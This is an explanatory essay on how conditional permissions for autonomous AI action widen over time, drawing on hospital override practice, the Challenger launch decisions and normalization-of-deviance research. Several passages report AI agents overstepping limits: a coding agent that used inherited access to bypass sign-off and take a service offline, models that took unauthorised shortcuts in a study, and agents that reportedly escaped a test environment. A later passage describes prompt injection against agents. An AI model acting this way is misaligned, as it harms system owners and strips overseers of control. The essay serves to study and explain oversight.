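# Conditional permissions for autonomous AI action and how they widen in routine practice

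## What a conditional permission contains and the ways it can widen

A conditional permission lets an AI system act without the usual human approval while stated conditions hold. The condition may be an emergency, an absent reviewer or a low-risk case. Organisations grant such permissions in software, medicine, driving and weapons, usually as exceptions to a rule that a person approves each action. Some of these exceptions stay rare, but others come to cover much of the ordinary work, either because evidence showed that the system could handle it or because money, staff or time ran short.

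In an invented example, a hospital's AI system drafts reports on X-rays, and a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) approves each report before the emergency doctors see it. On some nights the hospital has no radiologist, so the medical director adds an exception clause, the text that grants a conditional permission. Under this clause, the system may release reports by itself at night, but only if no radiologist is available. The arrangement has seven parts when written out in full.

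| Part | What it settles | In the night-scan clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default rule | What must happen when no exception applies | A radiologist approves every report before release |
| Trigger | What must be true before anyone may use the exception | It is between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m., and no radiologist is available |
| Scope | Which actions and cases the exception covers | Reports on wrist and ankle X-rays from the emergency department |
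| Duration | How long each use lasts, and when the permission itself ends | Each use lasts until a radiologist comes on duty; the permission ends on 30 June |
| Approver | Who may grant, renew or widen the permission | The medical director |
| Record | What the hospital keeps about each use | Time, reason and report; a radiologist rereads every report by noon |
| Reversion | How work returns to the default rule | The system holds reports again once a radiologist logs on, and for good from 1 July |

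Hospitals already run similar exceptions for their own staff. Under "break-glass" access, a clinician can override the normal locks on a patient's record in an emergency. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* gives the usual terms as a mandatory justification, an automatic log entry and a later review. The procedure in *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)*, a help page from the record-hosting service Patients Know Best, has most of the seven parts. The clinician declares a need for emergency access for the patient's safety, has access until the next log-out, and leaves an entry in an audit trail. The organisation's privacy officer receives a report of every such access, and a registered patient gets an email. The steps do not include approval of the individual case by a second person.

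Designers of AI systems often think hardest about the trigger and the approver. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), for instance, sorts human involvement under four headings: when to call a person in, whom to call, what kind of response to ask for, and which channel to use. The four headings do not include an end date, a record or a means of reversal.

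A record of each use matters because organisations remember their own use of exceptions badly. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, surveyed clinics and pharmacies that, according to central data, had used emergency access to the national health record in 2022. *Handling of personal information* reports that 65% of respondents said they had not used it, and only 37 organisations, about one in six, gave the right number of uses.

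Reversion works best when it is easier than expansion. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes that moving an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) to less autonomy should require no authorisation, while a person must authorise each step towards more. In the hospital, any doctor on the night shift could switch the system back to holding reports, but only the medical director could let it release more of them.

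### Approving, watching and setting limits

Under the default rule, the radiologist is a *human in the loop*, who approves each action before it happens. A *human on the loop* watches and can intervene, but the work goes ahead without any action on their part. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two by their causal roles. The process can't produce a decision without the person in the loop, while the person on the loop can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. The night-scan clause moves the radiologist from the first role to the second, so the system goes from "acts if the human approves" to "acts unless the human vetoes in time". Baum and Laux consider this a change of kind, whereas older scales of automation treat it as one more step.

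How much control remains depends on when the review happens. The noon reread comes after an emergency doctor has already sent the patient home or put the wrist in plaster. Baum and Laux call such review asynchronous. It can correct how the system behaves next week, and the hospital can phone the patient, but the report has already affected the patient's treatment. If the hospital instead held the night's reports for a batch check at 6 a.m., the radiologist could still stop a bad one. Baum and Laux would class that check with real-time oversight despite the delay.

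The medical director has a different kind of influence, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory, because she decides in advance what the system may do. They count this as human involvement only if the person can inspect how the system behaves in use and revise the limits; a choice that nobody can revisit is ordinary design. The record and the end date give her the chance to do both.

A sign-off still counts as a gate after it has become routine, but it may be a poor one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the "approval fatigue" that sets in when people face request after request.

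### Five ways the permission can widen

A conditional permission widens when people use it more often, more broadly or for longer. Much of this widening can happen without a change to its text.

The night staff gradually read the word "available" in the trigger more loosely. In January they treat radiologists as unavailable only when none is in the building or on the phone. By March they also do so when the radiologist on duty is busy with another patient, and by May when she would need forty minutes to get to the report. The log will show this change only if they write down their real reasons. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital whose staff relied heavily on exceptions to open patient records. So many entries carried pre-defined or uninformative reasons, and the log was so large, that auditing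 it for misuse was infeasible. The informative reasons did point to needs that the hospital could meet without exceptions.

An exception can also be used more often even when everyone reads the trigger strictly. If a radiologist resigns and the hospital goes from two uncovered nights a month to ten, the *exception rate*, the share of all cases that the hospital handles under the exception, rises fivefold. Rostad and Edsberg found uses of the exception "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". A review of hospital security research, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites Norwegian figures that show similarly heavy use. Staff had opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and about 45% of users had done so. These exceptions were for people rather than AI, and a high rate does not prove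 misuse, because the default rule may never have fitted the work.

Scope grows when the hospital adds chest X-rays, and later head scans, to the wrist and ankle X-rays. Each addition looks small because the software and the night shift stay the same, but missing a bleed in the brain is more dangerous than missing a crack in an ankle. Scope can also grow when a permission passes to a new holder. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned a bug to fix in December 2025. Amazon had granted that access for the engineer's own role, but it let the agent bypass the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. The agent deleted and rebuilt an environment, which took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Amazon tightened the review requirements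 afterwards.

On 30 June the rota still has a gap, so the director extends the permission to December, and in December she extends it again. A permission can also outlast its end date because nobody turns it off. Wang and colleagues classed 44 of 695 publicly reported incidents as "overextension of delegated authority", in which a grant stays available after its original conditions have changed. In one, Microsoft's Copilot kept returning stored material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The counts include only incidents that reached the press or incident databases, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

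Finally, the hospital may rewrite the default rule to match practice, so that at night the system releases limb reports and a radiologist checks a sample of them. The exception rate then falls to zero because these releases no longer count as exceptions. The interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a similar move to a human on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to build up confidence first and then "incrementally release the human". A defence project in the same study could not make this move, because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions.

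The effects of these changes multiply. Suppose ten wrist and ankle X-rays come in each night. With two uncovered nights a month for six months, the director has in effect agreed to 120 reports that no radiologist approves beforehand. If uncovered nights then rise to ten a month, adding chest X-rays doubles the nightly number to twenty, and one renewal extends the six months to twelve, the total becomes 20 × 10 × 12 = 2,400 reports. That is twenty times the original total, though no single change was larger than fivefold.

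In the cases above, people and organisations move the boundary. An AI agent can also overstep a boundary that nobody has moved, which is a separate problem of model behaviour and access controls. The hospital's system would do this if it opened a patient's psychiatric notes to improve an ankle report. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on tasks that offered a sufficient permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. The more capable models overstepped more often, in roughly half of their runs, although most of the tasks could be done within bounds. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt the models, so the result does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

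### Drift and authorised expansion

Widening is *authorised expansion* when a responsible body decides on it openly, based on stated evidence, and *drift* when nobody with authority has made a decision based on the evidence. Any of the five changes can happen in either way. The June renewal is drift if the director signs it because the rota still has a gap. It is authorised expansion if she first presents the noon rereads to the hospital's safety committee, with the number of fractures the system missed and the number that radiologists miss on comparable nights, and the committee records its decision and reasons.

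So neither a signature nor a sound judgement is enough to justify widening a permission. A night team that has quietly noticed how good the system is, and relies on it more, may be making a sound judgement about ankles. This is still drift, because nobody who answers for the result has looked at the evidence, and nobody will know when the judgement stops being sound.

The distinction matters partly because months without visible harm are only weak evidence that the system is safe. If the system misses a serious fracture in one report out of 100, the chance that it misses none in its first 20 releases is 82%. After 120 releases it is still 30%. Staff who see no harm will tend to relax, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how breaches of safety norms become normal practice when they repeatedly cause no disaster. The rereads, by contrast, would catch misses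 that never led to a complaint.

Widening a permission can be justified. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI in software security, says organisations should adopt higher autonomy under certain conditions, including that the action is reversible, an independent and measured check on the system exists, the decision cannot wait for competent review, and the volume would otherwise reduce review to rubber-stamping. It adds that approving every action at high volume catches fewer errors than auditing a sample within well-drawn limits. It also recommends recording each widening under the name of the person who decided it. The night-scan clause meets these conditions fairly well while it covers only wrists and ankles, because the hospital can usually recall a patient the next day and the noon reread is an independent check. Head scans would fail the reversibility condition, although they are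 also the scans for which waiting does the most harm.

Refusing to widen a permission also harms people. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every UK department replied, reports a 32% shortage of consultant radiologists, or 2,313 full-time posts. About four-fifths of the clinical directors who run the departments knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of delays caused by short staffing. Stephen Harden, the College's president, adds in *We spend millions on NHS outsourcing while cancer patients are stuck waiting* that nearly one million scan results took more than a month to be reported in a single year. Departments also spent £362 million in 2025 on overtime, temporary doctors and outside reporting companies, more than the missing consultants would have cost in salaries.

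The College campaigns for more radiologists, and the directors were reporting cases they knew of, not a measured rate of harm. Even so, a hospital that leaves an ankle X-ray unread until morning, or a head scan for longer, is making a choice that affects patients. It is less clear how much AI would shorten the wait. Three-quarters of UK departments already used some AI in 2025, and of those that used it to help interpret images, nearly three-quarters saw no effect on their workload. But a radiologist still reads the scan when using those tools, so the figures don't measure how much time a hospital would save by letting the system release reports alone.

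## How organisations come to treat an exception as normal

People who widen an exception rarely think they are doing anything dangerous. Night staff who come to count a busy radiologist as unavailable usually do so because the released reports have looked fine and patients have gone home sooner. Safety researchers have tried for decades to explain how such practices become normal, mostly using accident records. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, attributed this to cost and workload. Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, studied how people interpret warning signs, and Scott Snook, a US Army officer, studied how teams' habits diverge. René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, studied shortcuts that managers know about and tolerate. Others have only recently applied these ideas to AI.

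### Cost, workload and the safety boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as moving within boundaries set by financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers ask for efficiency, which moves work away from financial failure, and staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from overload. People also make small changes to how they work from day to day. Rasmussen compared these changes to the random motion of gas molecules, and the two pressures together push them towards the boundary of unsafe work.

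In the hospital with the night-scan clause, a full waiting room and a tired radiologist are reasons to let the system release more reports. Missed fractures are a reason not to, but they are discovered rarely, and often weeks later.

The safety boundary is also hard to see. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, so weakening one has no visible effect as long as the others hold. The night staff can read the trigger loosely without visible harm because a radiologist rereads everything at noon. A different manager may then cut the noon reread to a sample, believing that the night staff rarely use the exception. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and schedule, and for the harbour, had each made decisions to save time or money in their own area, and none could see the combined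 effect. He concluded that layers of protection tend to decay wherever pressure to cut costs dominates.

Rasmussen did not regard every departure from the rules as a fault. He noted that staff almost never follow written instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by "working according to rules". Even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions, often for good reasons. He also doubted that a wider safety margin would help for long, since people would adapt and use it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible to the people working near it and let them practise coping with it.

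### The O-rings of the space shuttle Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission that investigated, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the accident to a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and each joint had two rubber O-rings, the second a backup, to keep the burning gas inside. NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had not expected hot gas to touch either ring.

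NASA made the first exception in 1983. Tests had shown that the joint bent open under pressure, so the second ring might not seal if the first failed. In December 1982 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, therefore reclassified the joint as a single point of failure that could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts. On 28 March 1983, less than a week before the next launch, a senior official at headquarters waived that requirement. Two NASA managers told the Commission that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, which the official denied. Glynn Lunney, a former manager of the shuttle programme, testified that he had still expected the backup to work in most cases.

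Meanwhile, NASA kept finding damaged O-rings in the boosters it recovered from the sea after each flight. Some were in the field joints, which connect the booster's segments, and others were in the joint that holds the nozzle.

| Flight | What inspectors found | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inch into a first ring in a field joint | The top-level review before the next flight did not hear of it |
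| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion of first rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | They accepted it, having calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inch |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas had passed the first ring in two field joints and heated a second ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch; the second had lost 0.032 inch | Marshall imposed a launch constraint and then waived it for each flight |
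| 61-A, October 1985 | Gas had passed the first ring in two field joints, and a nozzle ring had eroded | The top-level review before the next flight did not mention it |

The 1984 decision rested on a calculation and a test. Engineers had cut 0.095 inch out of a ring and found that it still sealed under high pressure, which left a margin of about 5% over the worst erosion they had calculated. Later tests showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inch and still seal. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, compared this figure with the worst field-joint erosion seen so far, 0.053 inch, which gave a margin of more than a factor of two. The size of the margin therefore depended on whether he measured from the worst predicted damage or the worst observed damage.

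The calculation behind the 0.090 inch limit assumed that the first ring would seal, so it did not cover the damage on 51-B, where that ring failed. Mulloy responded in July 1985 with a launch constraint. Under Marshall's written definition, a constraint blocked launches until engineers had solved the problem or shown that it would not occur on the next flight. But Mulloy told the Commission that in practice his team had to look at the latest damage before each flight and check that it was within their experience. The team blamed the failure on a leak test run at too low a pressure, which could miss a ring that did not seal, so they raised the test pressure.

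Both NASA and Thiokol knew that the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and that hot gas came through the holes. In the first nine flights, inspectors had found damage in only one field joint. After NASA raised the test pressure for those joints, they found damage on more than half of the missions.

The constraint barred NASA from launching the shuttle with this problem unsolved, but Mulloy waived it for all six flights between July 1985 and mid-January 1986. The two levels of management above Marshall did not know that the constraint existed.

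In December 1985 Thiokol, at Marshall's request, proposed closing the O-ring problem reports, although its engineers were still working on a fix. When asked why he had recommended this, the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the Challenger launch, someone marked the problem as closed, so the launch constraint did not come up as an open item in Challenger's review. Mulloy said that the closure was a clerical error and that he had meant to keep the problem open.

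On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol engineers argued in a telephone conference that the next morning would be too cold for the rings. The joint would be at about 31°F (−1°C) at launch, and the coldest so far had been 53°F (12°C). The managers considered only the flights that had come back with damage, which included both cold and warm launches. When the Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the four coldest flights would all have been among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. This overstates the case a little, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but the managers could still have found the pattern. The Commission's chapter on NASA's safety staff noted that nobody had thought to invite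 a safety representative to the conference.

### Rule-breaking or rule-following

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. The shuttle flew with eroded O-rings and came back, so people assumed the risk was lower for the next flight. The Commission agreed, concluding that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time".

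In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) gives a different account of the same events, based on about 122,000 pages of NASA documents and her own interviews. She had chosen Challenger as an example of organisational misconduct. After more than a year, she checked three supposed rule violations against NASA's procedures and found that all three actions had complied. A waiver at NASA was a signed document that recorded an extra review and allowed an exception. The Commission had taken the word to mean "ignore". The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked Feynman, also appeared in the charts for other shuttle parts, because NASA's safety process required engineers to judge whether each part's remaining risk was acceptable.

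Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the *normalization of deviance* from her study of the Challenger launch decision. Engineers found an anomaly and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, concluded that the shuttle could fly with it, and set a limit on how much was tolerable. After the shuttle returned, that decision became a precedent for the next one. When more damage appeared, they repeated the process, starting from what they had already accepted. The engineers who opposed the launch in January 1986 had prepared many of the earlier charts that called the O-rings acceptable.

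Vaughan gives three causes, which she thinks produced the disaster only in combination. The first is this chain of precedents. The second is the "culture of production", in which engineers and managers had learned to regard compromises between cost, schedule and safety as ordinary professional work. The third is "structural secrecy", in which the organisation's layers hid the seriousness of the problem without anyone intending to. After the cold flight in January 1985, an 18-page analysis that discussed temperature was reduced to a one-page chart for the top-level review, and the chart omitted temperature. The signals were also confusing. Damage was intermittent, some flights returned undamaged after a fix, and when damage became frequent it no longer stood out.

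For 1984, Vaughan's account fits the evidence better than Feynman's. NASA had a calculation, a test and a stated limit, and it briefed the top level before flying again, which comes close to authorised expansion. For the summer of 1985, the Commission's case is stronger. Sally Ride, an astronaut and Commission member, put it to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joint was suspect too. He answered about the leak test. Mulloy had the authority to sign the waivers, but a signed waiver can still be drift. The people above him did not know what he was waiving, and the evidence had already gone beyond what the original decision covered.

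Vaughan may also understate how worried some engineers were. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned of a "catastrophe of the highest order" if a field joint failed. She argues that NASA staff would not have read this as a strong warning, since "catastrophe" was a standard category covering more than 700 shuttle parts. But in the same memo Boisjoly described his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is not standard wording. Another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report that October with the word "HELP!", and told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. When Vaughan sent Boisjoly her manuscript, he objected that she made the engineers "sound like puppets".

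### What people learn from a lucky escape

Vaughan's account depends on people treating a safe return as evidence of safety. Experiments can test that assumption without starting from an accident. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied near-misses, which they define as events where only chance prevented a failure. They proposed that people count these events as successes and so feel safer, even when the calculated risk is the same.

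In one experiment, participants judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that a flaw appeared but the craft survived by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, although he had made the same decisions as the manager whose mission failed.

In one experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather that could damage it. Everyone saw data on how often such damage occurred. One group also read about earlier near-misses, and that group was more willing to drive. This was a mistake, because participants already knew the odds. If the chance of damage is 30% per storm, a rover will get through three storms unharmed about a third of the time, and the chance of damage in the fourth storm is still 30%.

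NASA's engineers were in a harder position because they hadn't been given the odds. When the risk is unknown, a safe return is some evidence about it, though usually weaker evidence than people assume. The experiments therefore show that a lucky escape can make people bolder without good reason, but not how much of NASA's growing confidence was unreasonable.

The effect also depends on how people see the near-miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took fewer precautions the next time if they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more if they saw it as one that almost happened. The failed ring on 51-B could be seen either way. Mulloy first treated it as a disaster that had almost happened, and imposed the constraint. Once he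 had an explanation and a new leak test, the flights continued.

A hospital could apply this finding to how it words log entries. Staff are more likely to be reassured by "missed fracture, no harm" than by "missed fracture, patient returned by chance before the bone shifted", which makes clear that luck prevented the harm.

### Teams that drift apart and shortcuts that managers tolerate

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Almost two years of investigation found no single culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook explains the accident by *practical drift*, the slow separation of practice from written procedure. Each unit had adapted the common rules to its own daily work. The helicopter crews, for example, routinely used a different identification code from the one the fighter pilots checked for in that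 area. For years this did no harm, because the units seldom depended on each other. On the day of the accident they did, and each unit relied on the others to follow written rules that it no longer followed itself.

Snook identifies another risk, which one team cannot detect by looking at its own work. Night staff and day staff at the hospital may interpret "available" in different but sensible ways. If the day radiologists think the system releases reports only when nobody can be reached, they may give the noon reread to a trainee, who would then check far more reports than the arrangement was designed for.

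Amalberti, who worked on aviation and later on health care, started from Rasmussen's model and asked why practice so often settles outside the rules. He argued that a violation becomes the normal way to work because it saves staff time and gives the organisation more output, and managers who know about it say nothing. He called such practices "borderline tolerated conditions of use". They can stay stable for years, and colleagues often keep them within limits that everybody understands. The danger grows when nobody sees the practice as a violation any more, because some people then go further and no one is watching for it.

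The accounts disagree about whether the people involved know they are breaking a rule. Amalberti's workers know, and their manager silently consents. Vaughan's engineers believed they were complying, and on paper they were. The remedies therefore differ. A manager can end a tolerated shortcut by enforcing the rule or, if the rule is a bad one, by changing it. Enforcement would have done nothing at NASA, because the rules allowed the waivers. NASA would have had to make each waiver harder to get than the last, or send it to someone not working to the launch schedule. Snook's case calls for a regular check of what each team assumes about the others.

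### Testing a theory fitted to accidents

The main weakness of all four accounts is that they rely heavily on disasters. An investigator who knows that the O-rings failed can look back and find a series of steps leading to the failure. Vaughan criticises the Commission for this kind of hindsight. Fifteen working engineers took part in the telephone conference before the launch, and the Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching. But her own study also began with the Challenger disaster. NASA accepted known flaws in many other parts by the same process, and those parts did not destroy the shuttle. Her theory explains how a dangerous flaw can survive years of review, but an engineer in 1985 could not have used it to work out which of the accepted flaws was the dangerous one.

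The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues that written procedures never cover every situation, so people adjust all the time, and that these adjustments are why work usually goes well. Accidents and successes come from the same kind of behaviour, so if investigators study adjustment only after accidents, it will look like a cause of accidents. Organisations that work near their limits offer some support for this. A 1989 World Bank workshop on safety described "high reliability organizations" that had learned to operate both efficiently and safely close to the boundary.

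Rasmussen would have agreed with much of this, since he also thought that operators' departures from the rules were often sensible. But he argued that a sensible adjustment in one department can remove a protection that another depends on, without either department noticing. Hollnagel's argument does not address that problem. It does show that the gap between rules and practice is not a measure of danger, because safe organisations have one too.

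Vaughan's 1996 book on Challenger ended by warning that NASA was again under economic strain and that the same causes could produce another accident. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing another crew of seven. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the official report on the accident echoed the findings on Challenger.

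This prediction is better evidence than another explanation after the fact, but it is weaker than it sounds because it specified no part or date, and the shuttle flew 87 times without a loss between the two accidents. The official report is not an independent confirmation, because Vaughan testified to the investigating board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of the report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited*.

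In a fair test, researchers would pick a number of organisations before anyone knew the outcome, then record every anomaly and what each organisation did with its limits afterwards. The results would count against the theory if limits tightened after anomalies as often as they loosened, or if they loosened mainly when new tests justified it and hardly ever when a deadline was near. They would also count against it if organisations that loosened their limits without new evidence later had no more accidents than the rest. Because accidents are rare, the last comparison would need many organisations or many years. An organisation that rereads its cases can instead count the errors it finds, which are far more common.

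### The two applications to AI

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red, 2025), security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI. He describes a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. His main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent that reads it carries them out. Companies let agents act on web pages and documents, it mostly goes well, and so they relax or skip human oversight, mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security. Willison (2025), in a short commentary on the essay with the same title, adds that people may not take the problem seriously until an attack causes large and visible economic harm.

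The mechanism is plausible, and it is more dangerous here than in Vaughan's case because an attacker can look for the moment when people have relaxed, whereas the O-ring failures involved no attacker. But Rehberger argues by analogy. He offers "Most of the time it goes well" without giving a rate. To show normalisation, he would need to show that particular companies reduced their checks after a run of successes, without better evidence that this was safe.

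*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026) draws four mechanisms from the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the loss of independent oversight. It argues that all four are at work in the leading AI companies.

The Boeing case is the closest to a conditional permission for a machine. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down by itself, but Boeing first designed it to do so only in rare situations when the nose pointed steeply upward. During development, Boeing gave the system more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after faulty sensor data activated the system.

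The paper offers no comparable record for AI and describes its contribution as conceptual. It cites safety researchers who resigned from AI companies, and an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another organisation's systems. The incident proves that the containment failed, but not that earlier successes had led anyone to weaken it. The paper acknowledges that its evidence would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. It also cites a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalisation in every industry examined, from oil and gas to rail. This makes it likely that AI companies have the problem too, but because normalisation is so common, finding it in a company isn't enough to show whether that company is close to an accident.

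The paper proposes a way to tell learning from normalising. Researchers would compare successive versions of the companies' published safety policies and note whether each change made the rules stricter or looser. Changes should follow new safety findings if the companies are learning, whereas the rules should loosen after competitive events, such as a rival's release, if they are normalising. The test is practical because the documents are public, but findings and releases often arrive in the same month, so their effects would be hard to separate. The test would also miss any widening that happens without a change in wording. At NASA, the written definition of a launch constraint stayed the same through all six waivers, and only the flight-by-flight records show what the constraint had come to mean.

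## How staff shortage turns an exception into the main route

If the number of X-rays grows faster than the number of radiologists, the hospital with the night-scan clause could end up releasing most of its reports unread, even if nobody there grows careless or reads the trigger loosely.

### A model of reviewer capacity

A simple model shows how fast this can happen. It is an illustration and does not describe any real hospital. Suppose that N cases arrive each day and that the staff can properly check C of them, which is their *reviewer capacity*. They check as many as they can, and the exception covers the rest:

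exception rate = max(0, 1 − C/N)

If 1,000 cases arrive each day and staff can check 950, the other 50, or 5%, go through unchecked. The table shows what happens if the number of cases then grows by 10% a year.

| Year | Cases a day | Exception rate if capacity stays at 950 | Exception rate if managers cut capacity by 5% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 1,100 | 14% | 18% |
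| 2 | 1,210 | 21% | 29% |
| 3 | 1,331 | 29% | 39% |
| 4 | 1,464 | 35% | 47% |
| 5 | 1,611 | 41% | 54% |

Cases grow by 61% in five years, but if review capacity stays fixed, unchecked cases grow thirteenfold, from 50 a day to about 660. The reviewers were already fully occupied, so every additional case goes through unchecked under the exception. This makes a low exception rate fragile. At the start, 1% more cases means ten more a day, which is 20% more exceptions. If 5% of the reviewers are off sick, the number of exceptions almost doubles.

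To hold the rate at 5%, the organisation would need capacity for about 1,530 cases a day by year five. Its managers may not see why they should pay for that, because the exception lets cases go out unchecked instead of forming a queue. Without it, 50 unchecked cases a day would become a queue of 1,500 within a month, and the complaints would give managers a reason to hire. When a reviewer resigns, they can leave the post empty and the work still goes out on time. The saving shows up in this year's budget, while the extra errors appear later and may never be traced.

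The last column of the table represents this feedback, in which managers cut capacity because the exception takes the overflow. By year five, more than half of the cases go through unchecked, and the exception has become the main route. The 5% cut is an assumption, and in a real organisation the cuts might grow as people got used to unchecked work, or stop after the first serious error.

In both versions, staff use the exception only when its trigger condition is met. The widening is still drift, because nobody with authority has decided that 41% or 54% is acceptable.

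The model uses averages, although cases arrive unevenly. If 900 cases arrive one day and 1,100 the next, reviewers who can check 1,000 a day have enough capacity on average, but 100 cases still go unchecked every second day, which is 5% of the total. The model also doesn't account for the possibility that some of those cases could wait until a quiet day.

Capacity isn't fixed either. Reviewers under pressure can check more cases by checking each one less carefully, which lowers the exception rate but also the quality of review. The model also treats all cases as equally risky. If staff send only the simplest cases through the exception, a rate of 41% may do less harm than a rate of 5% that includes head scans.

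Checking everything afterwards works only when the shortage is temporary, because the checking takes staff time too. The noon reread in the night-scan clause works because the radiologists are short of time only at night and can catch up the next morning. Once cases exceed capacity over the whole day, the radiologists can't reread every released report, since a proper reread takes about as long as an approval.

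Finally, the model assumes that people use the exception only when capacity runs out. Two hospital practices that don't involve AI show how far this is true.

### Nurses and drug cabinets

An automated dispensing cabinet is a locked, computerised store of drugs on a hospital ward. By default, a pharmacist must check a doctor's order before the nurse can take the drug out. In an emergency, the nurse can override the cabinet and take the drug before the check.

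Slow pharmacy checks do not explain every override of an automated dispensing cabinet. *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides* (Paterson, Manning and Schmidt, 2022) compared the time when the pharmacist approved each order with the time when the nurse gave the drug in a children's emergency department. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on the cabinets, reports that about 27% of the department's overrides were unnecessary because the pharmacist had approved the order by the time the patient received the drug.

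The nurses in those cases gained nothing by overriding, though they could not have known how quick the pharmacist would be. The other 73% are harder to interpret, because a nurse who gives a drug before the check may be dealing with an emergency or may just be tired of waiting for the pharmacy. The review includes a survey of nurses in Qatar in which 55 asked the pharmacy to enter prescriptions faster, one of their most common suggestions. So both habit and slow checks probably play a part.

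Hospitals have no agreed limit on overrides. In *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets*, Said, Joosub and colleagues (2024) studied a Saudi hospital that had set its own limit of 5%. The hospital's override rate over three months was 1.9%, but only three of the 664 overrides met every condition for proper use. The researchers concluded that the limit should be well below 5%.

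But a lower limit would not fix most of the problems they found. Only 11% of the overrides involved orders that were not urgent. Far more had faulty records, such as a missing doctor's order (34%) or a spoken order that nobody wrote down (32%). Many of these patients may have needed the drug at once, but the hospital can't tell without a proper record. It could therefore halve its overrides without knowing whether the rest were justified.

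A large US Veterans Affairs hospital reduced overrides in its surgical intensive care unit. *Implementation of Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) Initiatives* describes a 60-week study, from January 2019 to February 2020, of three measures backed by ISMP, a non-profit that collects reports of drug errors. The hospital taught nurses one to one about overrides, listed the drugs for which they could use them, and restricted their override access.

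The teaching significantly reduced overrides, and the reduction lasted. The list had no significant effect. The access restriction had a significant effect only on infusions of the painkiller fentanyl, the item nurses overrode most often. The monthly override rate for all drugs in the cabinet, which the researchers counted from November 2019, fell from 7.63% to 2.90%.

Teaching nurses does not add pharmacists, so the result suggests that many of the overrides had come from habit or misunderstanding. It is weaker evidence against the list and the restriction, because the teaching seems to have come first and left fewer unnecessary overrides for them to prevent. The study also followed only one unit, and it measured only override rates, so it can't show whether patients then waited longer for their drugs.

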